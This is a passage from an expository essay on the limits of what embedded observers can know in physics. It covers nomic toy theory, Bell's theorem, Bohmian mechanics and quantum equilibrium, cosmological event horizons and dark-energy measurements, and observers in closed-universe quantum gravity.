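In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues argued that an observer could supply its own ready state. Since it has access to its own position, it could check whether that position was 0 and measure only if it was. Gonda and colleagues have since withdrawn this argument. One problem is that the position may not be 0. If an observer has ten particles and each could be at any of three positions, the chance that all ten are at 0 is 1 in 59,049.

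A more serious problem is that "measure only if your position is 0" is not a permitted interaction. Suppose the object has position 1 and every momentum is 0. An observer at position 0 measures the object and moves to position 1, while an observer already at position 1 does nothing and stays there. Both starting states lead to the same final state, but an interaction between the two particles that preserves brackets must take different starting states to different final states.

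Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022) found a related restriction in *Toys can't play*. They treated an agent's action as a measurement followed by an operation that depends on the result, and modelled both steps as physical processes in Spekkens's theory. They proved that such an agent cannot use its result to choose which of two overlapping states of knowledge to prepare. For instance, "position 0" and "momentum 0" overlap because a particle can have both. Only an agent outside the theory could choose which of the two to prepare.

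No process within nomic toy theory can make a ready state more informative, so the information must come from elsewhere. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the universe may have begun in a special, low-entropy state, and that observers have relied on that state ever since. Sunlight, for example, might give living things a steady supply of matter in predictable states. An observer that relies on such a source can support its assumption about its own starting state by induction but cannot prove it. Its record determines something about the object only if that assumption is correct.

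This account does not explain why the supply should stop at half. If the early universe could provide particles whose position is known, it might also provide particles whose position and momentum are both known, and then the limit would disappear.

### From the model to real instruments

A real instrument rarely has a momentum that is either exactly known or completely unknown, but these are the only options that a ready state in the model allows. Suppose that positions and momenta are real numbers and that the interaction has an adjustable strength g, so that the observer's position becomes Q + gq and the object's momentum becomes p − gP. If the observer knows its starting position to within ΔQ and its starting momentum to within ΔP, then

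- it can infer the object's position to within ΔQ/g;
- it disturbs the object's momentum by an amount that it knows to within gΔP.

The product of these two uncertainties is ΔQ × ΔP, whatever the value of g. Classical mechanics, unlike quantum mechanics, sets no minimum for that product, so a classical engineer could reduce both uncertainties together as much as he liked by preparing the pointer more carefully. Fankhauser and colleagues reply that the usual arguments for unlimited precision in classical mechanics depend on the assumption that the apparatus starts with a known momentum. They are right, but an engineer may be justified in making that assumption.

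The restriction to linear laws also excludes some interactions that ordinary classical mechanics allows. For example, a third particle with position s could act as a switch, through an interaction energy of s × q × P. The observer would measure the object if s were 1 and leave it alone if s were 0. This interaction preserves brackets but is not linear. Gonda and colleagues point out that smooth classical laws are approximately linear for very small changes around a given motion, and that their theorems can describe those changes. They do not prove corresponding theorems for large changes.

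Choosing position as the partial record also needs justification. Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have exact positions, involves a similar choice. Gonda and colleagues suggest that a variable might qualify as a record if other systems can copy it reliably, but they leave this for future work.

They also model only one observer at a time, so their theorems do not cover what two observers could learn by comparing records, or what one could learn about another, as in the Wigner's friend thought experiment. Their observer cannot decide whether to measure position or momentum, so someone outside the model has to choose the interaction.

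## Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

An observer in nomic toy theory who is uncertain about a particle's state is ignorant of a fact. Many physicists have hoped that quantum uncertainty is also ignorance of this kind. Einstein was convinced that quantum theory uses probabilities only because it describes physical systems incompletely.

The standard quantum description of a system is its wave function. Between measurements, the wave function changes according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. But the same measurement on two systems with the same wave function can give different results. *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* (Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì, 1992) argues that if a measurement is a physical process like any other, the two systems probably differed in some property that the wave function leaves out. Physicists call such a property a hidden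 variable.

Louis de Broglie proposed a theory with hidden variables in 1927, and David Bohm revived and extended it in 1952, although for decades many physicists believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved hidden variables impossible. In de Broglie and Bohm's theory, an experimenter's choice of what to measure on one particle can instantly affect another particle far away. In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that, under a few assumptions, every hidden-variable theory must allow such influences.

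### Bell's theorem

Suppose a source produces pairs of electrons and sends one of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Each measures the spin of their electron along one of three axes, 120 degrees apart, and gets up or down. Quantum mechanics allows a source whose pairs always give opposite results when Alice and Bob choose the same axis.

Suppose that the pair leaves the source with a hidden state λ that determines the results in advance. Alice's result depends only on λ and her own axis, and Bob's only on λ and his. For instance, λ might give Alice up, up and down on axes 1, 2 and 3. It must then give Bob down, down and up, because they never get the same result on the same axis.

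Each of Alice's results for the three axes has only two possible values, so at least two of the three must be equal. In the example, her results for axes 1 and 2 are equal, so if she measures along axis 1 and Bob along axis 2, they get opposite results. There are three pairs of different axes, and whatever λ is, at least one pair gives opposite results. If Alice and Bob choose their axes at random, their results should therefore be opposite in at least a third of the runs in which their axes differ.

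Quantum mechanics predicts opposite results with probability (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the axes. At 120 degrees this is 1/4, which is below the limit of 1/3. Experiments have confirmed quantum correlations that break limits of this kind, so at least one of the assumptions about λ must be false.

Bob's choice of axis may affect Alice's result, as it does in Bohm's theory. The physicist Antony Valentini, in *Signal-Locality in Hidden-Variables Theories*, points out two further assumptions in the theorem. The first is that the hidden state and the choices of axis have no common cause. If they had one, the source might not produce "up, up, down" whenever Alice and Bob were about to compare axes 1 and 2. The second is that the choices do not affect the hidden state backwards in time. Some physicists deny that each measurement has a single result, as in the many-worlds interpretation.

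Bell's theorem limits how far ignorance can explain quantum uncertainty, not what an observer can know. It shows that ignorance of ordinary local facts would not produce the 1/4. In nomic toy theory, what Alice's instrument records depends only on the particles that reach it, so the theory cannot be the whole explanation of quantum uncertainty.

### Particles guided by a wave

Bohmian mechanics, as physicists now call Bohm's theory, gives up locality. The complete state of a system consists of its wave function ψ and the actual positions of its particles. The wave function obeys Schrödinger's equation as usual, and it also fixes the velocity of each particle:

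v_k = (ħ/m_k) Im(∇_k ψ/ψ)

Here m_k is the mass of particle k, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇_k is the rate of change with respect to that particle's position, and Im denotes the imaginary part. Roughly, each particle moves in the direction in which the phase of the wave increases fastest. For several particles, ψ is a function of all their positions at once, so one particle's velocity can depend on the position of a distant particle.

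In de Broglie-Bohm theory, the particles' positions are the only hidden variables. When an electron passes through the magnet of a spin measurement, it goes up or down depending on where in its wave it started. A measurement of momentum can give a result that the particle did not have beforehand. *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics* (Valentini, 2024) gives the example of a wave made of two equal parts, one with momentum p and the other with −p. The phases cancel and the particle is at rest, but the measurement separates the two parts and the particle leaves with one of them, so the result is p or −p and never 0. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that in every hidden-variable theory, quantum measurements cannot all reveal values that were already there.

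Observers are made of the same particles, and their records are arrangements of particles, such as ink on paper. After a spin measurement, the joint wave function of the electron and the observer still contains both results, like the state Ψ₊ of the earlier example. But the actual particles occupy only one part of the wave function, so the observer records only one result. The empty part has no further effect unless the two parts later overlap, which is very unlikely once air and light have interacted with the instrument.

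The theory must also reproduce the Born rule, by which the probability of finding a particle at a place is |ψ|² there. Suppose many systems have the same wave function and their particles' positions are distributed according to |ψ|². The particles' velocities then change the distribution exactly as Schrödinger's equation changes |ψ|², so the two remain equal. Dürr and colleagues call this distribution quantum equilibrium. While it holds, Bohmian mechanics makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics.

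### Why no record can do better than the wave function

In Bohmian mechanics, a particle always has an exact position. Dürr and colleagues argue that an observer cannot know more about that position than its probability distribution, |ψ|², however good the instruments are. They call this limit absolute uncertainty.

They divide the universe into an object and its environment, which includes the observer, the instruments and all records. Let x stand for the possible positions of the object's particles and y for those of all other particles, and let X and Y be the actual positions. The universe has a wave function Ψ(x, y). Putting the actual positions of the environment into it leaves a function of x alone, the conditional wave function of the object:

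ψ(x) = Ψ(x, Y)

This agrees with the wave function that a physicist would normally assign to the object. Now suppose that the positions of all the particles in the universe are in quantum equilibrium. The probability of x and y together is then |Ψ(x, y)|². To find the probability of x given the actual environment, one fixes y at Y and rescales so that the total is 1:

P(X = x | Y) = |ψ(x)|²

The result is strong because Y includes the exact position of every particle outside the object. Any record is a feature of Y, so it cannot be better evidence than Y.

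For example, suppose that a particle is in one of four boxes, and that a detector's pointer swings left for boxes 1 and 2 and right for boxes 3 and 4. The joint probabilities are:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointer right | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If the pointer is on the left, the conditional wave function covers boxes 1 and 2 equally, and each has probability 1/2. The particle may actually be in box 2, but nothing outside the particle indicates box 2 rather than box 1. A detector with four pointer positions would show which box the particle is in, but the conditional wave function would then cover only that box. An observer can always get a finer record, but doing so narrows the conditional wave function correspondingly.

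A narrow wave function soon spreads. If an observer locates an electron to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity afterwards is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle thus follows from a theory in which every particle has an exact path.

There is only one universe, so a probability distribution over all its particles has no obvious meaning. Dürr and colleagues use |Ψ|² only to define which starting arrangements are typical. Suppose a laboratory holds 1,000 atoms, each with a wave function divided equally between the left and right halves of its container. In the overwhelming majority of starting arrangements, about 500 atoms are on the left. Now suppose someone selects 200 atoms using a record that supposedly marks the ones on the left. Any such record belongs to the environment, so it is as likely to mark an atom on the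 right as one on the left (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem), and about 100 of the selected atoms will be on each side.

The limit applies to knowledge of the present state. An experimenter can prepare an atom with a broad, known wave function and then measure its position accurately. The experimenter now knows both the wave function and the position the atom had just before the measurement, but the measurement has narrowed the wave function, so this knowledge no longer describes the atom's current state. As in nomic toy theory, an observer can sometimes retrodict what they could not have predicted.

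Dürr and colleagues also allow an exception when the observer is part of the object. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the friend makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory. The laboratory's wave function covers both possible results, but the friend knows which one occurred. She has an advantage over an observer outside because her record of the result is part of the laboratory, so she can know more about the laboratory than its wave function expresses.

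### Did the universe start in equilibrium?

Absolute uncertainty follows from the laws only with the added assumption that the starting positions were typical by the standard of |Ψ|². Dürr and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that it is the only natural one that keeps the same form over time. If the standard were |Ψ|⁴ at one moment, for example, the equivalent standard at another moment would be extremely complicated.

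Valentini objects that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes the Born rule at the beginning of the universe to derive the Born rule now. This is a little unfair, since Dürr and colleagues derive something new, the frequencies that observers would find within a single universe. But a standard of typicality cannot show that the actual universe is typical. Dürr and colleagues hold that the universe's wave function started in a highly improbable state, because separate objects in thermal equilibrium are nearly independent, so no records could exist. If the initial wave function was so unusual, the initial particle positions might have been unusual too.

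Valentini thinks the universe may have begun out of quantum equilibrium and reached it later, much as a hot drink cools to the temperature of the room. To measure the distance from equilibrium, he divides the possible positions into small cells and computes

H = Σ ρ ln(ρ/|ψ|²)

where ρ is the actual fraction of systems in each cell and |ψ|² is the fraction that the Born rule predicts. Suppose the Born rule gives four cells a quarter of the systems each. If all the systems are in one cell, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. If they occupy two cells equally, H is 0.69, and if they occupy all four equally, it is 0.

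Valentini reports a simulation of particles in a two-dimensional oscillator whose wave function combined 25 energy states. H fell roughly exponentially, to about a third of its value in each period of the wave function. With only four energy states, H sometimes stopped falling before it reached zero because the particles stayed in part of the available region. Valentini expects ordinary matter to be extremely close to equilibrium after its long and violent history.

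The simulations show that relaxation can happen, but a general proof is harder. According to *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2026), Aurélien Drezet and Craig Callender have objected that averaging over cells cannot establish relaxation, and that nothing guarantees a steady approach to equilibrium. Valentini's theorem shows only that H never exceeds its starting value, and it assumes that the starting distribution has no detail finer than the cells.

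Valentini's theorem assumes that the starting distribution has no intricate detail inside each cell. It needs this assumption because the laws of Bohmian mechanics work equally well in reverse. A simulation that approaches equilibrium will move away from it when run backwards from its end, and the reversed run starts with the kind of detail that the theorem excludes. So Valentini also needs an assumption about how the universe began, though it is weaker than assuming |ψ|² because it permits many other starting distributions.

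More recently, he has argued that the Born rule could not have held at the very beginning. *Bohmian singularity resolution and quantum relaxation in Bianchi type-I quantum cosmology* (2026) explains that the wave function in one approach to quantum gravity cannot be normalised, meaning that the total of |Ψ|² is infinite and cannot be rescaled to 1. If this is right, |Ψ|² could not have been an ordinary probability distribution over starting arrangements.

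### What observers could do without equilibrium

An observer with access to matter out of equilibrium could locate particles more precisely than their wave functions allow. Suppose a particle and an instrument's pointer each have a wave function one millimetre wide, and they interact so that the pointer moves by one hundredth of the particle's distance from the centre. The pointer then moves by at most about 0.01 millimetres, which is so small compared with the width of its own wave function that the particle's wave function hardly changes.

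In equilibrium, the observer learns almost nothing from such a weak interaction, because the pointer could have started anywhere within a one-millimetre range. But if the pointer came from a nonequilibrium source whose particles always start within 0.0001 millimetres of the centre, the observer could multiply its final position by 100 to find the particle's position to within 0.01 millimetres, even though the particle's wave function was still a millimetre wide. Valentini calls this subquantum measurement. It is the quantum counterpart of preparing a classical pointer more carefully.

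Outside equilibrium, observers could also send messages faster than light. In Bohmian mechanics, suppose that Alice and Bob use identical equipment to measure 800 pairs of electrons along the same axis, and that Alice gets 400 ups and 400 downs. According to Valentini, a quarter of Alice's results would have been different if Bob had turned his axis by 90 degrees. In equilibrium, 100 ups would have become downs and 100 downs would have become ups, so Alice would still have counted 400 of each and could not have detected Bob's choice.

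Out of equilibrium, the changes need not balance. If 150 ups became downs and only 50 downs became ups, Alice would count 300 ups and 500 downs, and she could tell from her own results that Bob had turned his axis. Valentini proved that in every deterministic hidden-variable theory that reproduces quantum statistics in equilibrium, any departure from equilibrium would allow signals, except for special distributions in which the changes cancel.

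Without equilibrium as an explanation, it would seem an odd coincidence that nature contains instantaneous influences and exactly enough randomness to hide them. Valentini compares the situation to the heat death of the universe, in which there is plenty of heat but no temperature difference to drive an engine. In *Hidden Variables and the Large-Scale Structure of Spacetime*, he concludes that many supposedly fundamental constraints of quantum theory are contingent features of one special distribution.

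If Valentini is right, an observer could in principle overcome absolute uncertainty, but not through better engineering, because matter in equilibrium stays in equilibrium, just as no process in nomic toy theory makes a ready state more informative. The observer would have to find matter that had never reached equilibrium. Valentini suggests looking for it among particles that stopped interacting with everything else very early in the universe's history, or for its traces in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from that period.

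### Could being embedded explain quantum theory?

Bohmian mechanics explains why observers made of particles face quantum uncertainty, but it takes the wave function and Schrödinger's equation as given. A more ambitious idea is that a world with no quantum laws might look quantum to observers inside it. Gonda and colleagues invite explanations of this kind.

In *Epistemic horizons and the foundations of quantum mechanics*, the physicist Jochen Szangolies proposes that the limits on knowledge in quantum theory come from self-reference. He draws on earlier work about undecidability, including Aerts's argument about observers. The central step is a diagonal argument like Turing's. Suppose someone numbers all the states of a system and all the yes-or-no measurements on it. One can then define a measurement whose result in each state is the opposite of what the measurement with the same number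 gives in that state. This measurement differs from every measurement on the list, so no theory based on the list can predict the result of every measurement in every state.

The argument proves that the list is incomplete, but quantum uncertainty requires more than that. The world of three bits has eight states and 2⁸ = 256 possible yes-or-no questions, so a list that pairs one question with each state must leave out 248 of them. Yet all 256 questions have definite answers in every state. To get uncertain results, one must also assume that a state can settle only the questions on the list, which is close to assuming the limit that the argument was meant to explain. The diagonal step also doesn't involve angles between axes, so it cannot yield the 1/4 without further physics.

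*Some Philosophical Remarks on Unobservability* (Poletti 2025), an unreviewed preprint, claims that quantum mechanics is logically necessary even in classical, deterministic worlds without chaos. If the claim covers every such world that contains observers, nomic toy theory is a counterexample, because its observers would never see the quantum correlations that Bell's theorem concerns.

*The Incompleteness of Observation* (Maybaum, 2026), another unreviewed draft, treats whatever lies beyond the cosmological horizon, the limit of what can ever send us a signal, as the hidden part of the system. Bell's theorem still applies, because it makes no assumption about where the hidden variables are. If the distant region affects Alice's result in a way that depends on Bob's axis, the proposal is nonlocal. If the region only shares a past with the laboratory, that past would have to link the hidden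 variables to the experimenters' choices. Both options need a mechanism, which the existence of a horizon alone does not provide.

### What a derivation would have to reproduce

Uncertainty alone is not enough to derive quantum theory. Spekkens's toy theory qualitatively reproduces much of quantum theory, as Fankhauser and colleagues note, even though every measurement in it reveals a pre-existing value. A successful derivation would also have to account for the results that rule out such a model, including those of Bell and of Kochen and Specker.

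A derivation would also have to explain why the correlations are stronger than local hidden states permit but weaker than a ban on signalling would permit. In the three-axis experiment, hidden states without distant influences make the results opposite at least 1/3 of the time when the axes differ. Quantum mechanics allows this fraction to fall to 1/4 but no lower. A ban on signalling alone would allow it to be 0, so that Alice and Bob always got the same result on different axes and opposite results on the same axis. Neither could send a signal if each still got up half the time whatever the other did.

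Valentini's theorem implies that, if the underlying world is deterministic, observers' uncertainty about the hidden variables must also follow almost exactly one particular distribution, because nearly any other would let them send signals.

Limits that come from being embedded in a system tend to vary from one observer to another, as they do among Wolpert's devices and among observers in nomic toy theory. By contrast, every observer outside an electron faces the same uncertainty principle, with the same constant ħ, whatever the observer's size or starting knowledge. Bohmian mechanics produces this uniform limit by including ħ in its laws and assuming that all matter is in the same equilibrium. A derivation from embedding alone would have to explain why such different observers all face the same limit.

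## Events beyond a causal horizon

The limits in the previous sections apply even to objects within an observer's reach. Other events are hidden only because they are too far away. The Sun is eight light-minutes from Earth, so if it had gone dark five minutes ago, every record on Earth would be the same as if it were still shining. People reasonably infer that it is shining, but their records do not determine whether it is. They need only wait three more minutes to find out whether it went dark five minutes ago. Waiting does not help with events beyond a causal horizon, the boundary past which no signal will ever reach the observer.

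### Light cones and cosmic distances

An observer's past light cone at a given moment consists of the events whose light arrives at exactly that moment. Slower signals come from events inside the cone. An event outside the cone cannot yet have affected the observer, so none of the observer's records at that moment depend on it.

The universe is expanding, which makes it harder to say how far the cone reaches. Cosmologists use three distances that people often confuse:

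| | Meaning | Present value (billion light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle horizon | How far away the most distant objects are now whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang | 46 |
| Event horizon | The distance beyond which events happening now will never become visible to us | 17 |
| Hubble radius | The distance at which the expansion carries galaxies away at the speed of light | 14.5 |

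In *Expanding Confusion*, Davis and Lineweaver list 25 misleading or easily misread statements on the subject, many of them from textbooks. Astronomers routinely observe galaxies receding faster than light, for example, though Richard Feynman supposed that nobody ever could. Light that sets out towards us from a place receding at 1.1 times the speed of light at first gets farther away, at a tenth of the speed of light. But the Hubble radius also grows, and if it overtakes the light, the light is then in a region that recedes more slowly and can start to approach us, so the Hubble radius is not a horizon. All the light we now receive from the universe's first five billion years or so began by moving away from us.

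The particle horizon is much farther away than 13.8 billion light-years because the space that light has already crossed keeps stretching behind it. Another common mistake is to ignore this stretching and calculate the distance only from the 13.8 billion years that light has had to travel.

### Calculating the two horizons

Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today, so that a = 1 now and a was 1/2 when galaxies were half as far apart. In a short time dt, light covers a distance c dt, which corresponds to c dt/a at today's scale. The sum of these steps from the Big Bang to the present time t₀ gives the particle horizon, and the sum from now onwards gives the event horizon:

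D_particle = c ∫ dt/a(t), from 0 to t₀

D_event = c ∫ dt/a(t), from t₀ to ∞

The values depend on the present expansion rate H₀ and on the shares of matter, Ω_m, and dark energy, Ω_Λ. Dark energy is the unknown cause of the acceleration of the expansion. If its density is constant, substituting u = 1/a gives

D_event = (c/H₀) ∫ du/√(Ω_m u³ + Ω_Λ), from u = 0 to 1

In 2018 the Planck satellite team published an expansion rate of 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) for a universe of 31.5 per cent matter and 68.5 per cent dark energy. With these values, c/H₀ is 14.5 billion light-years and the integral is 1.15, so the event horizon is 16.7 billion light-years away. Davis and Lineweaver's rounder values give 15.9 billion. The particle horizon is about 46 billion light-years away with either set.

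We can therefore see many galaxies whose present state we will never see. With the Planck values, we see a galaxy that is now 30 billion light-years away as it was when the universe was about 0.6 billion years old. If we kept watching, its image would age more and more slowly and grow redder and fainter. The image would approach the galaxy's appearance when the universe was 4.8 billion years old but never reach it, because light that left any later will never arrive. The event horizon encloses only about 5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, so this is true of most of the galaxies whose light could have reached us.

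### A horizon that depends on the engine

A spaceship can create a causal horizon by accelerating, even in space that does not expand. Suppose a ship starts from rest and its crew feel a constant acceleration a (from here on, a no longer stands for the scale factor). Its engine adds the same momentum every second, so at time t, by clocks at the launch site,

v/√(1 − v²/c²) = at, which gives v = at/√(1 + (at/c)²)

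The ship approaches the speed of light but never reaches it. Adding up its speed over time gives the distance travelled:

x = (c²/a) × [√(1 + (at/c)²) − 1]

Now suppose that at the moment of launch somebody sends a flash of light after the ship from a distance d behind it. The ship's lead over the flash is

d − c²/a + (c²/a) × [√(1 + (at/c)²) − at/c]

The last bracket shrinks towards zero but is always positive, so the lead reaches zero, and the flash catches the ship, if and only if d is less than c²/a. The horizon at launch is therefore c²/a behind the ship, which is 0.97 light-years at one g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth.

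This horizon exists only if the engine never stops. Suppose the flash starts exactly 0.97 light-years behind the ship, and the crew switch the engine off after 0.73 years. The ship is then moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, with the flash 0.48 light-years behind. The flash gains on it at 40 per cent of the speed of light and arrives 1.2 years later. The flash passes the launch site after 0.97 years whatever the ship does, so the horizon depends on the ship's motion, not on the place.

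Whether an event is beyond the ship's horizon therefore depends on what the ship does later. The crew cannot determine this from their instruments unless they already know the engine will run forever.

### Black holes

An observer who stays outside a black hole can never receive a signal from inside, however they move. They could learn about the interior by going in, but no message they sent from there would get out. An astronaut who fell into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about four million suns, would have at most about a minute inside to make observations before reaching its centre. Many physicists now expect that the faint radiation a black hole gives off eventually carries out information about what fell in, though in a hopelessly scrambled form.

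Like the spaceship's horizon, the cosmological event horizon is different for every observer. If astronomers lived in a galaxy on our event horizon, we would be on theirs. As with the black hole's horizon, we cannot remove it by switching off an engine. A traveller who left now at nearly the speed of light could reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away and see events there that nobody on Earth ever will. But by then the expansion of the universe would have carried Earth too far away for a message to reach it.

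### Whether the horizon is permanent

The integral for the event horizon runs over the whole future, so its value depends on how the universe will expand. If the scale factor grows in proportion to t², the integral of 1/t² from t = 1 onwards never exceeds 1, and light leaving now can cover only a limited distance. If it grows as t^(2/3), as in a universe that contains only matter, the integral increases without limit, and light from any event will eventually reach us. In general, there is an event horizon if the expansion keeps accelerating in this way, but not if it slows down and continues forever.

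If dark energy is constant, the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and the event horizon will level off at about 17.5 billion light-years. If dark energy fades away, there may be no event horizon. Maybaum's draft treats whatever lies beyond this horizon as the hidden part of the physical world, so without a horizon it would have no hidden part. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a more remote possibility, that the universe will eventually collapse in a Big Crunch. A collapsing universe would also have an event horizon, because time would run out before some of the light arrived.

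The strongest evidence that dark energy may be changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. DESI maps galaxies to measure a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe. Pairs of galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 490 million light-years apart than chance would suggest, and cosmologists use the apparent size of this separation at different distances to work out how the universe has expanded. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) explains that the pattern alone is not enough to determine how dark energy behaves, so cosmologists combine it with observations of the cosmic microwave background and of exploding stars called type Ia supernovae.

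According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's second set of results, combined with microwave background data, favoured varying dark energy over constant dark energy at 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy that large would arise by chance about once in 500 cases. Physicists usually require 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, to claim a discovery. Adding supernova data changed the significance to between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue.

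The highest figure has since fallen to 3.2σ, after the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the supernovae in the catalogue behind it. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might change, with three supernova catalogues, and found evidence of change at between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result in July 2026 also moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Some cosmologists remain persuaded, including Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who told Schilling that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI has finished its five-year map, with 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Ta Nea's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) says that the first papers on the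 full data should appear by 2027.

These papers could establish that dark energy has changed without settling whether we have an event horizon. The most common formula describes dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density:

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Here a is the scale factor, and w = −1 means a constant density. Suppose w₀ is −0.75 and w_a is −0.9. If the formula still held when the universe had doubled in size, w would be +0.15, dark energy would be thinning out faster than matter, and there would be no event horizon. But cosmologists chose the formula to fit the past, when a was less than 1, and other formulas that fit the past equally well can imply different futures. Present records allow an inference about the event horizon but do not determine whether there is one.

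### Evidence that will disappear

If dark energy is constant, later observers will have much less evidence about the universe than we do. Krauss and Scherrer (2007) argue in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* that astronomers in the far future will be unable to discover that the universe is expanding or that it began with a Big Bang. They consider each of the main kinds of evidence.

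Astronomers in the far future will be unable to observe the motion of distant galaxies. Gravity will merge the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours into a single galaxy. In roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will carry all other galaxies beyond the event horizon. Light they emitted earlier will keep arriving for a while, but its wavelength will increase until no instrument can detect it. Astronomers will then see one galaxy surrounded by darkness, which is roughly how most astronomers pictured the universe in about 1900.

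The microwave background will fade too. By about the same time, its typical wavelength will have grown from a millimetre to a metre, and its intensity will have fallen by a factor of about a trillion. Later it will become undetectable from inside the galaxy, because the thin gas between the stars blocks radio waves below about one kilohertz. Krauss and Scherrer calculate that the background will fall below this frequency before the universe is 50 times its present age, while the longest-lived stars are still shining.

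The Big Bang left behind a mixture of light elements, about a quarter of it helium. Stars are adding to the helium, whose share of ordinary matter may eventually reach 60 per cent. They also destroy deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is now the best evidence of the original mixture. Astronomers now measure deuterium in distant gas clouds, which will eventually be out of sight.

Future astronomers could not use Einstein's theory of gravity to infer that the universe is expanding. The theory implies that a universe filled evenly with matter must generally expand or contract, but they will see a single lump of matter in empty space, which the theory also allows. They could work out from the ages of their stars that their galaxy had a beginning, but not what kind of beginning it was.

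The astrophysicist Avi Loeb later pointed out that one kind of evidence would survive. The merged galaxy will occasionally eject a star at high speed, and once the star is far enough away, dark energy will make it recede faster and faster. Astronomers who tracked such stars could measure this acceleration and detect dark energy, but it would not reveal the Big Bang to them. They could also inherit our records, if any survived, but they could not check them by observation.

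Krauss and Scherrer add that when the universe was a tenth of its present age, observers could not have detected dark energy because its effect on the expansion was still too small. We happen to live at a time when both the expansion and its acceleration can be observed. Something equally important may have disappeared before anyone existed to observe it.

### Entropy and the size of a record

A horizon may also limit how much an observer inside it can record. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Gary Gibbons and Hawking extended this to the cosmological event horizon in 1977. In units of Boltzmann's constant, the entropy is

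S = A/(4L²)

where A is the area of the horizon and L is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A horizon with a radius of 17.5 billion light-years has an area of 3.5 × 10⁵³ square metres, so S is about 3 × 10¹²².

Entropy, S, is the logarithm of the number of possible states. Some physicists have proposed that everything inside the event horizon, including the observer, has only about e^S distinguishable states. If they are right, no record could exceed about 5 × 10¹²² bits, even if the observer used all the matter available.

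Any actual observer would hold far less, because a body packed with too much information collapses into a black hole. The largest black hole that fits inside a cosmological horizon has only a third of that horizon's original entropy. *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) puts the entropy of a human being at about 10²⁴.

The bound is still a conjecture. Nobody has measured the entropy of a horizon, and the formula for it combines quantum theory with gravity in a way that no experiment has tested. If dark energy fades, there may be no horizon for the bound to apply to. Breuer's theorem holds for an observer of any size, so it does not depend on the bound. The bound would add an absolute limit on the length of a record, but it would not identify any particular fact that an observer could not learn.

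### A universe with only one state

Applying quantum theory to a whole universe has recently led to a stranger problem. In a closed universe, space is finite but has no edge, and a traveller who keeps going straight may return to the starting point. Our own universe might be closed. Quanta Magazine's *Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe* reports that Juan Maldacena applied a formula developed for black holes to such a universe and found that it had only one possible quantum state, while even a single bit has two. Other calculations gave the same answer, even though a closed universe should have room for stars, planets and people.

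One of these calculations counts states by how much they overlap. The overlap of two quantum states is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can distinguish them perfectly. The overlaps between all the states on a list form a matrix M. If the list has n states and all are perfectly distinguishable, M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum of its diagonal, Tr M, is n, so (Tr M)² is n², while Tr(M²) is n. These are equal only if n is 1. Harlow and colleagues explain that in a closed universe they are always equal, however many states the list seems to contain. The method adds up contributions from every possible shape of spacetime, including shapes that connect separate copies of the universe, and these connections make states that seem different overlap.

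Breuer's theorem would not apply to a universe with only one state, because it requires two possible states of the whole in which the observer's state is the same. The state of such a universe would be trivial to determine, but it would contain no information about anything the observer sees. Harlow and colleagues take the one-state result to mean that a closed universe has no external observer, and that a useful description has to start from an observer inside it.

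They therefore change the rule for comparing states. Decoherence makes certain features of an observer, such as the position of a pointer, behave classically. The new rule copies these features into an imaginary system outside the universe before it compares two states. The average squared overlap between different states then falls from 1 to roughly e^(−S), where S is now the observer's entropy. For a human, this overlap is too small to measure, so the world looks as varied as it should. The number of states available to the observer is about e^S, so a more complex observer has more states and a more precise physics.

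Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues proposed a different rule at about the same time in *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (2025). They count only the shapes of spacetime in which the observer exists continuously from the initial state to the final one. In their model, the number of states depends on the strength of gravity and not on the observer's size. A small observer still cannot learn much, because its entropy limits its records, but there is more that it does not know. The two proposals disagree about whether an observer's capacity limits the world it describes or only its knowledge of that world.

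A special rule may also be unnecessary. *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026) keeps the single state and obtains predictions by assuming certain observations and working out what follows from them. The predictions are stable because observers can access only a small part of the universe. In *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026), the model's own physics produces something that plays the role of the observer, and the model then has more than one state.

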